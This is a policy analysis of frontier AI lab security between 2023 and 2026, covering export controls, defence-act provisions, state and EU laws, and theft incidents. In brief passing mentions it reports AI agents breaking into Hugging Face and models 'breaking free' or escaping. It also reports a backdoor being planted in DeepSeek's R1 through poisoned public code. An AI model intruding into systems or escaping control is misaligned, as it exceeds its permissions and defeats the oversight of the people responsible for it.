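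*Situational Awareness* was about competition. In June 2024, seven months before DeepSeek released R1, Aschenbrenner argued that leaks to China would decide who built superintelligence first. He also worried about losing control of AI, and wanted America to keep a large lead partly because he thought it would give researchers time to make AI safe.

Catastrophic harm became a prominent concern again in 2026, when Mythos showed how good a model could be at hacking. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) connected the June order to growing fears of catastrophic cyber risks, though the administration had cut its request for early access from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Congress paid more attention to models that escape than to foreign spies. American officials still worried about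 China, but they could now point to dangers from powerful models that did not involve it.

### New beliefs or new readers?

One explanation for the change in 2025 is that R1 gave people evidence that Chinese labs were closer than many Americans had thought. The distillation disclosures later suggested one reason why. Another explanation is that companies' beliefs had changed little, but they were now writing for an administration that wanted to hear about dominance and disliked talk of safety.

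Companies' statements to other readers that year help to separate the two. In May 2025, two months after its letter to the White House, Anthropic tightened its security because it could not rule out that its new model would help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In its public report on the change, Anthropic said it might turn the new measures off if it found that a model was not dangerous enough to need them. That makes much more sense if the aim is to prevent misuse than if it is to keep valuable technology from China, because a model that is no use to a terrorist can still be valuable to a rival. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI*, a post that also advertised rewards for reporting security flaws, referred to "adversaries" in general.

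Anthropic asked for information sharing, NIST standards and procurement requirements in 2023, when it stressed upheaval and misuse, and again in 2025, when it stressed export controls. Because these requests stayed the same, its reasons probably did not change completely. In 2025 it also asked for security clearances and more intelligence on foreign AI, which fit a greater concern about China.

Companies therefore seem to have changed how they wrote mostly because their readers changed. This need not be dishonest, since someone can have two reasons for supporting a policy and give an official the one that official cares about. A change in beliefs better explains the White House's shift in 2024, because Biden was already president when he adopted the rivalry argument. Under Trump, the two explanations are hard to separate, because the election brought in officials with different beliefs and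 companies were then writing for those officials.

### What the China argument does to policy

Someone worried mainly about terrorists should concentrate on protecting model weights. A terrorist group can run a stolen model, but it lacks the chips and engineers to make use of a better training method. China has both, so an official who wants to preserve the American lead also has to protect algorithmic insights. Proposals to protect these insights include the most intrusive measures in the debate, such as dividing researchers into compartments and limiting what they may discuss.

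Suspicion of foreign staff is another likely but not inevitable result. Biden called for protection against foreign spies, but in the same memorandum he declared that bringing skilled foreigners into American AI was "a national security priority" and ordered agencies to attract and vet them. Trump's replacement memorandum offers companies help with vetting but has no similar passage about welcoming foreigners. A week after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic temporarily cut off the company's foreign employees from its best models.

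The China argument also ties lab security to export controls. According to Just Security, the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 14%. Stolen or distilled models reduce the value of that advantage. But if the goal is to preserve the American lead, chip controls may look better than securing labs, because they can slow a Chinese lab without slowing an American one, whereas strict security slows the American lab first. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites sources who said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Chip controls would not, however, stop a criminal gang from stealing an American model.

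Trade policy is also negotiable. In January 2026 the administration made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some advanced American chips, and it had already suspended a rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries as part of a trade truce. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the April accusation could complicate Trump's visit to Beijing. An official might reasonably delay a sanction to get a trade deal, but delaying security measures for the same reason would be reckless if the model could help design a pathogen.

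Competition can even put weights at greater risk. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), the Action Plan treated spreading American technology abroad as central to American leadership in AI. If American companies serve their best models from data centres in more countries, more sites will hold copies of the weights.

The two arguments differ most clearly on whether the United States should help other countries secure their labs. Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and a terrorist group steals it. People in Chicago and Shanghai would both be in danger, so an American who fears a catastrophe should want Chinese labs to have good security too. The United States paid to secure Russian nuclear material in the 1990s for much the same reason. An American who cares only about staying ahead of China has no reason to help a Chinese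 lab keep its secrets, and might prefer that American spies could read them.

In 2023 Anthropic wanted good security practices "widely diffused among industry", and in 2024 OpenAI called security "a team sport". But Anthropic's 2025 requests on lab security mentioned foreign cooperation only with the Five Eyes intelligence agencies. Just Security proposed putting the three Chinese companies on the export blacklist but leaving an exception for talks about AI safety and risk, modelled on the existing one for work on technical standards. Such an exception could let American and Chinese engineers discuss how to keep model weights from terrorists, if both governments allowed it.

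## Which recommendations governments adopted

Advocates' reasons changed between 2023 and 2026, but many of their requests stayed the same, which makes it possible to compare them with what the US federal government had done by early December 2026. The scorecard uses five grades:

- Adopted: a rule or programme that does what advocates asked is in force.
- Partly adopted: something narrower is in force or has been published.
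- Promised, not delivered: a law, plan or presidential order commits the government to it, but officials have made no result public. A law that tells officials to write a rule counts as a promise until they write it.
- Adopted, then reversed: the measure took legal effect and the government later withdrew it.
- Not adopted: the government has made no clear public commitment, or has ruled the measure out.

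| Recommendation | Federal grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labs report their security measures to the government | Adopted, then reversed | Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order |
| Security conditions for model weights and chips abroad | Adopted, then reversed | The Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025 |
| Standards for high-security data centres | Promised, not delivered | In the Action Plan, but no published standard |
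| Intelligence channels between agencies and labs | Partly adopted | Public warnings about distillation; other channels are unclear |
| Faster security clearances | Not adopted | No public fast track for lab staff |
| Government help with staff vetting | Promised, not delivered | Offered in NSPM-11, with no public results |
| Government penetration testing of labs | Promised, not delivered | The NSA tests models; tests of labs' defences are only promised |
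| NSA security guidance | Partly adopted | Required by law, but published advice covers distillation and incidents |
| Procurement conditions | Promised, not delivered | Congress ordered contract rules that do not yet exist |
| A general security mandate | Not adopted | Only bills in Congress, though the EU has a mandate |
| Funded SL5 research | Not adopted | No public programme on the proposed scale |
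| Licensing of developers | Not adopted | Trump's June 2026 order ruled out using it to create licences |
| A government-run project | Not adopted | Private companies still direct frontier development |

Nothing earns the top grade, and four of the thirteen recommendations are promises whose results the public has not seen.

### Measures that did not last

Biden's 2023 order required developers to tell the government how they protected their model weights, and it lasted less than fifteen months. His National Security Memorandum of October 2024 formally remained in force longer, but its deadline for recommendations on detecting foreign threats fell on 22 January 2025, two days after he left office. Officials had until April to identify the parts of the AI supply chain that foreign states could most plausibly disrupt or compromise.

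The memorandum gave agencies tasks but left labs free to choose their own defences. It also made the AI Safety Institute the labs' main government contact for voluntary testing, a role CAISI inherited. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, so the agencies had formal instructions to work on the problem for more than 19 months. How much of that work they finished is not public.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 came closer to imposing a security standard on companies. It controlled exports of unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and set security conditions for storing such weights abroad. Data centre operators that wanted large numbers of American chips also had to meet requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and staff.

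The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Officials complained that the rule burdened American companies and offended the many countries it placed in its second tier. Neither complaint was about protecting weights. The security conditions were dropped along with the chip quotas they were attached to, though they would not have applied to a data centre in California.

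### Three sections of the 2026 defence act

Most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), as Kraus (2026) pointed out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Congress has to pass this bill every year, so an AI provision can become law without a separate AI bill. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has three sections that relate to lab security.

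| Section | Whom it binds | What they must do | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | The Defense Department | Write a cybersecurity policy for the AI it uses, and review its own practices | Policy by 16 June 2026; report to Congress by 31 August |
| 1513 | The department, then its AI contractors | Create a security framework and put it into contract rules | Progress update by 16 June 2026; none for the framework or rules |
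| 6601 | The NSA | Write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states | None |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists threats that the Pentagon's policy must address, including tampering with models and "model extraction". The section could improve security within the military, but it places no duty on labs. An August opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, treated the section's report as still to come. Both that report and the section 1513 update go to congressional committees, and neither section requires publication, so outsiders could not easily tell whether officials had missed a deadline or met it without announcing it.

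The NSA's task in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) is closer to what advocates wanted, and resembles the voluntary playbook that Jason Ross Arnold had endorsed. The agency must identify which parts of AI development would help a rival state if its spies reached them. RAND's 2026 study left labs to decide which of their algorithmic insights most needed protection, and the NSA's guidance could help them decide. But labs can ignore the guidance, and the NSA can classify it, in which case a lab whose security staff lack clearances might be unable to read it.

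By mid-October the House had passed its version of the next defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). An early text from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a July commentary, identifies autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' capabilities as the main subjects of the AI provisions in the two drafts. The incident programme might reveal flaws in models the Pentagon has bought, but it would do little to protect a lab's research network.

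### One recommendation from proposal to contract rule

Procurement conditions have a longer public history than most of the other requests, and they got as far as an act of Congress.

Anthropic recommended security requirements for government AI suppliers in July 2023 and again, more narrowly, in March 2025. Mitch and colleagues then designed a stricter version for RAND that also covered how a developer built its models. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says it "directly advocated" for section 1513. It expected the section to give suppliers a commercial reason to build in security from the start.

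Congress chose something closer to RAND's version. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) applies to any company with a Defense Department contract to develop, deploy, store or host AI that the department acquires. It covers weights, source code, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms" used in development. The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems and should give them protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. Congress did not use RAND's levels, but this protection is well above ordinary corporate security.

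If the Pentagon bought a lab's current model while the lab was training a better one, the framework would cover the current model and the methods behind it, but not the new weights, which a spy would want more. The lab may end up protecting both models if they sit on the same servers. Otherwise, it can leave the newer one where it is until the Pentagon buys it.

Congress also told the department to weigh better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues doubted that the Pentagon would balance the two evenly, because Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy included the line "speed wins". They urged Congress to examine the June update closely. Kraus was more hopeful about cybersecurity, where he thought Congress and the Pentagon broadly agreed.

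Congress wanted the framework, as far as feasible, to extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon had created after finding that contractors were certifying security they did not have. But on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, due to begin on 10 November, and started a review, as it announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026). That phase would have made certification by outside assessors much more common. The first phase, in which contractors assess themselves, stayed in place.

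The Pentagon was therefore supposed to build its AI rules on CMMC, which had temporarily gone back to the practice it was meant to replace. In October a task force outlined short- and medium-term steps for fixing long-standing problems with CMMC, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). None of this repeals section 1513, but the department could write AI requirements separately, since Congress allowed it to take "other similar action".

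The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that CMMC itself began with the defence act for the 2020 fiscal year and was finalised only in autumn 2025. If the AI rules take as long, they will arrive in late 2031. They might come sooner, because the Pentagon can now extend an existing scheme, but even two or three years would be a long time compared with the life of a frontier model.

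Civilian agencies may be the first to issue a binding rule. The law blog Password Protected described a proposed contract clause from February 2026, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems", that would place new requirements on companies supplying AI to the federal government. More than three years after Anthropic's post, procurement efforts have produced a good statute but no published rule that binds labs.

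### What came of the Action Plan

The July 2025 plan called on agencies to help companies protect their innovations, and its clearest results are warnings. In September 2026, three agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six Chinese companies and described how these companies disguised their requests to American models, for instance by routing them through resellers that hide a user's location. They advised American labs to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, to give suspected copiers worse answers, and to share information with cloud companies.

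Labs had requested this sort of information sharing, although some of the details need checking. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September. The advice is also of little use against an intelligence service that copies weights from a server, because doing so does not require an account.

In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies, including NIST's AI centre, published guidance on preparing for and managing AI incidents. It could help a lab after a break-in, but it is not the guidance on theft and sabotage that section 6601 calls for.

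The plan's standards for military and intelligence data centres appear to be unfinished, since Rosen and Covino were still asking agencies to speed them up in spring 2026. The plan's proposed information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC, now overlaps with the Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws that Trump ordered in June. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind much ordinary sharing of cyber threat information, expired on 30 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), and in April Congress was considering whether to renew it. Agencies can still publish warnings without such a law, but companies may be more hesitant to share what they know.

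NSPM-11 committed the government to more than the plan had. Its deadline for setting up partnerships with willing labs passed on 3 October 2026, and there has been no public account of the results. In July, *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel 2026) still argued for checks based on individual risk, which would let labs keep hiring foreign researchers. There has been even less progress on clearances. NSPM-11 also directed officials to buy advanced models faster, but this doesn't shorten the wait for labs' security staff to be cleared.

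DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA had taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme. The programme tests models rather than the defences of the labs that hold them, so it is not the penetration testing that RAND and others recommended.

### Security duties in the states and the EU

The strongest binding duties come from outside the US federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan that includes how they secure unreleased weights. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Each company chooses how much protection to promise, as it would under the later federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan.

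New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach as California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends that approach on the grounds that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That argument is less persuasive against a rule that only names the attackers a lab must withstand.

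The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to fine providers for violations since August 2026. The Act does not define "adequate", but the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 provides some detail. Companies that sign the Code must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including insiders and outside criminals. They must also protect unreleased model weights until they publish or securely delete them.

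Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show that it meets its legal duty in some other way. Several American labs signed, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the code and the three state laws among the pieces Congress could use to build a national system. The code's rules on theft exempt any model less capable than one that anybody can already download, which follows the marginal-risk argument that Meta made in 2024.

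California requires a lab to report a theft of model weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a spy copied an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the lab would not have to report it there, but a signatory of the EU code would have five days to tell the Commission about a serious breach of that kind. In either place, the lab could report the theft only if it detected it.

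### Requests that went nowhere

Nevo's proposed sprint towards SL5 needed money, and no public programme comes close to its scale. The software audits alone would be a large job, since a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines, according to the Institute for Progress. NSPM-11 allows joint research with labs but is not a funded plan for full SL5 data centres. Congress did support spending on other ways to keep American technology from China. Kraus noted that the 2026 defence act authorised $150 million a year for two years to run a programme restricting American investment in sensitive Chinese technology.

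Trump's June 2026 order disclaimed mandatory licensing, although the Commerce Department briefly imposed a licence on Anthropic later that month. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) argued in October that an unreleased federal framework now worked as a licence in practice. Even if that is right, the licence covers only the release of a model, whereas Gladstone had wanted licences that would also make companies protect what they built.

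No government has merged the labs or taken over their research. Trump's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, has the Energy Department combine its supercomputers and scientific data into an AI platform for research. Officials compared it to the Manhattan Project, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still decide which models to train and where.

### How far to trust the grades

A recommendation may become law without any influence from the people who published it. Anthropic, RAND, Americans for Responsible Innovation and several others all wanted federal purchasing to improve AI security, and the Pentagon already had its own reasons to worry about contractors. An advocacy group's statement that it lobbied for section 1513 is good evidence that it tried, but can't show that Congress would have acted differently without that lobbying. So many proposals used similar wording that it is impossible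 to divide the credit among them.

Secrecy is a bigger reason to doubt the low grades. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined the testing programme. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret, safety measures* (Tucker, 2026) reported on work that officials were doing with companies out of public view. The agencies could be vetting researchers and running test attacks on lab networks every week, and could have sensible reasons not to announce it. Some of the promises graded as undelivered may therefore have been kept. But secrecy also leaves Congress with little idea of how many labs take part. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still argued that Washington needed to stop treating lab security as a private business decision.

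The recommendations that got furthest appear to be those that gave work to agencies instead of labs. Writing guidance and warning companies about Chinese copying placed little burden on developers and suited an administration that wanted to compete with China. Popularity mattered less than one might expect. The Center for AI Policy's *The Elite Eight* listed better security at frontier labs among eight ideas with broad support, yet the federal government never imposed a general security duty on labs.

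The legal form of a measure also affected whether it lasted and what it required. Presidents acted fastest, but their successors or their own officials undid their measures within months. Congress was slower and left the details of its procurement requirement to the Pentagon, so the requirement is still law but has not yet changed what any contractor must do. California and the EU brought binding duties into force by letting companies largely decide their own level of protection.

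## Why the positions differ

Three years of proposals have not settled whether AI labs should have a general security duty. People who have read the same reports still disagree, because they answer seven questions differently:

- How likely is a foreign state to steal from a lab, and how much would that harm other people?
- Do a company's own losses give it enough reason to prevent a theft?
- Can the government make a lab harder to break into?
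- How much does strict security slow research?
- Can rivals get most of the benefit from distillation or open-weight models instead?
- How soon will AI be powerful enough for a theft to be decisive?
- How far can people trust the state with power over the labs?

### One programme, different numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foreign intelligence service has a 10% chance each year of stealing a lab's best model. A theft would cost the lab $20 billion and the country $200 billion, including the lab's loss. A security programme costing $3 billion a year would halve the risk.

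Removing five percentage points of risk is worth $1 billion a year to the company, so it declines to spend $3 billion on it. The same reduction is worth $10 billion a year to the country, more than three times the cost.

| Case | Yearly chance of theft without the programme | With it | Company's gain | Country's gain | Worth $3 billion to the country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10% | 5% | $1 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
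| Theft is less likely | 2% | 1% | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | No |
| The programme removes only a tenth of the risk | 10% | 9% | $0.2 billion | $2 billion | No |

People can reject the programme either because they think spies rarely succeed or because they think spies will get in whatever a lab does.

Even with the original numbers, the country might not need a mandate, because the company would accept the programme in a partnership where the government paid a little over $2 billion of the yearly cost. A penalty of the same size would also work, but the highest fine in the Great American AI Act draft comes to only $365 million a year. The company would save money by paying the fine instead of complying, unless a court ordered it to comply.

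### What thieves have taken so far

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier model weights by the end of 2025, but thieves have taken other secrets. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, described three cases in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after Anthropic announced Mythos, describes several security lapses at the company.

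| Date | What happened | What got out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files | Information on AI chips and other technology | Toner |
| 2023 | A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system | Algorithmic insights | Toner |
| March 2026 | Anthropic set up its website software incorrectly | Early information about Mythos Preview | *Closing the AI Security Gap* |
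| March 2026 | Anthropic exposed the source code of its Claude Code application by mistake | Source code | *Closing the AI Security Gap* |
| April 2026 | Hackers breached Mercor, which supplies training data to leading labs | Four terabytes of data | Toner |
| April 2026 | Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access | Use of the model | *Closing the AI Security Gap* |

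The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. Ding's case is the only one in the table with a proven connection to China. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The other incidents still matter, because a lab that exposes its own code by accident or loses track of a contractor's access would probably struggle against professional spies.

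*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) describes a clearer public example of sabotage, in which a Western researcher planted a hidden backdoor in DeepSeek's R1 at almost no cost by altering text in public code repositories. A state could presumably do the same to an American model.

Evidence that states have already stolen weights is weaker than the number of people citing it suggests, because those people were largely repeating one set of anonymous interviews from Gladstone's 2025 report. Mahmood relied on the report when he told a House committee that insiders believe such thefts happen regularly. Arnold had already used it, and Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley apparently cited it too when they wrote to nine AI companies in April 2026.

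*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is too low to stop theft by states, but it does not score each company separately. Anthropic has some defences closer to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run. However, it limits outgoing data through its network, while SL4 requires hardware to do this. Anthropic's policy is consistent with the estimate, since the company expects to need a higher standard to stop theft by states, especially if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

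If the estimate is right, the chance of theft depends mostly on how badly a capable state wants the weights. Mahmood, Arnold and Gladstone assume that China wants them very much. Members of Congress have sought more information from the labs. According to the Office of Senator Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), the two senators asked how many people could access each company's weights and whether the company would report a theft to the government. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna was still asking the labs for data on known attempts that autumn.

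### Who bears the loss

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could endanger a developer's business and erase years of national advantage. Whether the company will pay for protection depends on how those two losses compare.

Someone who trusts market incentives can point out that OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026. If a theft destroyed a tenth of that, the company would lose about $85 billion. Cutting the annual risk of theft by five percentage points would then be worth $4.3 billion a year to OpenAI, so it should buy the $3 billion programme without being told to.

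If a spy agency stole OpenAI's model weights and kept the theft secret, the company's value might hardly change. A criminal gang selling the same weights online would probably hurt the company much more, so labs have the weakest commercial incentive to defend against the attackers that worry governments most.

People also disagree about how much the public would lose. Mitch and colleagues note that Meta's chief AI scientist called fears of such threats "preposterously ridiculous". Someone who shares the scientist's view has little reason to want more security than the company would buy for itself.

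### What government help is worth

RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called for official help partly because the government has intelligence that labs cannot buy.

In July 2026, however, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies had not kept up with Chinese spying. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because counterterrorism had taken resources from it. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) added that the White House had told the FBI and intelligence agencies to protect quantum research but had no equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

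The witnesses wanted the agencies to do more. A sceptic could use the same evidence to argue that official help would remove a tenth of the risk rather than half. Mahmood's answer was to improve the agencies with expert staff and $50–100 million a year for CAISI. This would be a partnership, because labs could still decide whether to ask for advice.

### What strict security costs researchers

In the original example, the country gains $7 billion a year after paying for the programme. If the programme slowed research enough to cost the country more than that, it would do more harm than good. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the delay. Mitch and colleagues warned that strict rules could put American labs at a disadvantage if Chinese competitors did not face similar ones.

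Rules about staff could be particularly damaging to labs. Banks and Grassley asked each company how many Chinese nationals it employed and which jobs they could not hold. According to Mahmood, about 38% of the top AI researchers at American labs and research institutions took their first degree in China. If even a few of them lost access to important work, a lab could lose people who are very hard to replace.

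The burden also depends on how much of the lab the rules cover. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with internal models that are more dangerous than the company's public ones, including versions without safeguards. Most other work could continue as before. The essay also recommends that labs ask employees how they would prefer to work under tighter security, because proposals that ignore the burden on staff are unlikely to be adopted.

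Accelerationists may reject even this, whereas Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run suggests that its leaders think some delay is affordable.

### Can rivals get the benefit without stealing weights?

The NSA, CISA and FBI concluded in September 2026 that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. Toner had told senators in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs kept up, because their researchers were also innovative. The agencies may have had better information than Toner, but they based their conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the copying, not on published measurements of how much the Chinese models gained from it.

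Mahmood saw another sign of distillation in the steady gap between American and Chinese models, which has averaged about seven months since 2023. He thought independent research would produce a less regular gap. But a company that learned from published papers or newly hired staff would also tend to lag by a steady amount.

Even very effective distillation leaves some reason to steal weights. Toner explained that distillation can speed up parts of training but cannot copy a whole model. It also requires access to the model's answers, so outsiders cannot use it on a model that a lab keeps to itself. In August, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) asked how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful undisclosed models.

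Open-weight models could make a theft less valuable. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy and performed close to the frontier. In the example, the programme is no longer worthwhile if the country's loss from a theft falls below $60 billion.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares open weights to encryption, as Chilson and Whitehair did, and prefers hardware controls. The comparison does not apply to unreleased weights, and even a seven-month lead can matter if the stolen model is as good at hacking as Mythos.

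These beliefs affect which defences people want first. At an April hearing, Khanna asked whether distillation was the most significant threat. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, said leading researchers attributed China's rapid progress to distillation and American chips, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). Mahmood stressed model weights, which he said the country was "not in a position to safeguard" if China decided to steal them. An official who believed Alperovitch might spend money on catching fake accounts and chip smugglers before helping any lab reach SL4.

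### How soon it matters

Toner told the Senate that the heads of the leading labs expect AGI within two to five years. They have products to sell, but she noted that top researchers outside their companies share this view. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks are doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. At that rate, capabilities would improve roughly eightfold in a year instead of threefold.

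Arnold argued that short timelines call for immediate regulation, because secure data centres take years to build. But short timelines also make each month of delay in development matter more to someone who thinks the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage. Two people who expect AGI in 2028 can therefore hold opposite views on SL5. Someone who expects it in 2050 has time to run trials before regulating.

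### Power over the companies

Events in 2026 gave people reasons to fear both the government and the labs. That spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more people access to Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The company then switched off two other models in response to the Commerce Department's June letter.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce withdrew the restriction after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Supporters of mandates can say that pressure achieved in under three weeks what years of requests had not. Opponents can reply that officials used a power with no published standard, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence back.

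Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* focused more on the risk of leaving such decisions to companies. Anthropic had chosen not to release Mythos widely, but nobody could have forced it to hold the model back, and the next company might choose differently. The article therefore called for regulators to have the power to pause a release.

Some critics of the June order support strong government powers if the rules are public. Representatives Obernolte and Franklin, who back the FRONTIER Act, joined two Democrats in a letter asking what criteria Commerce had used and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). In an August letter, Senate Democrats asked for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence.

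The government can also learn more about the labs without controlling them. Toner argued that the information officials most need, such as test results and companies' reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient, overlaps little with the secrets spies want. Confidential reporting would therefore burden the labs less than giving the government the power to stop their work.

### Facts, values and money

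Better evidence could resolve some of these disagreements. A confirmed theft of frontier weights would weaken the argument that the risk is only theoretical, and a working SL4 pilot would show how much that level of security slows researchers down.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. In the example's second case, the programme costs $3 billion and prevents an average loss of $2 billion. A cautious official might still fund it, just as people pay more for home insurance than they expect to claim. People also disagree about whether a company may risk other people's safety, and about whether to fear officials or chief executives more. An accelerationist who welcomes leaks because they spread technology would not change position after seeing better proof of spying.

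Commercial interests explain some of the remaining differences. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. Closed labs sell access to their models, while Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model. Research organisations also have funders. Gifts from Open Philanthropy, which also funds work on catastrophic AI risks, partly paid for Mitch and colleagues' work, though RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

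| Group | Is theft by a state a serious danger? | Do companies have enough reason to prevent it? | What should government add? | Do they trust it with power over labs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilson and Whitehair | Not discussed | They rely on courts and markets | Targeted fixes for market failures | Very little |
| Meta | Yes, most companies could not stop a determined thief | No clear position | Common standards | Not to restrict open models |
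| OpenAI | Yes, especially from China | It accepted a legal duty in 2026 | Intelligence, clearances and testing | Yes, but not to block releases |
| Anthropic | Yes, from well-funded attackers | It wanted procurement conditions as well | Intelligence, clearances and standards | It proposed letting government block releases, but later circulated a weaker draft |
| Trump administration | Yes, with most emphasis on distillation | It mostly relies on voluntary action | Warnings, testing and offers of help | It disclaimed licensing, then briefly imposed a licence |
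| Institute for Progress | Yes | No, because labs are racing | Help with building, in return for better security | Yes, to set conditions on help |
| Gladstone and Arnold | Yes, and probably already happening | No | Vetting, intelligence and strict oversight | Yes, including binding rules |

Self-interest alone does not predict several of these positions. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) reports that more than 25 companies signed the July 2026 letter against restricting open weights, including Microsoft and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* reports that OpenAI later signed too, although it mostly sells closed models, while Google and Anthropic were not on the list.

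OpenAI asked Congress in June to make companies protect their unreleased weights, a requirement that could still leave them free to publish others. Mahmood's institute supports Trump's AI agenda but wants a much larger budget for the government's AI centre.
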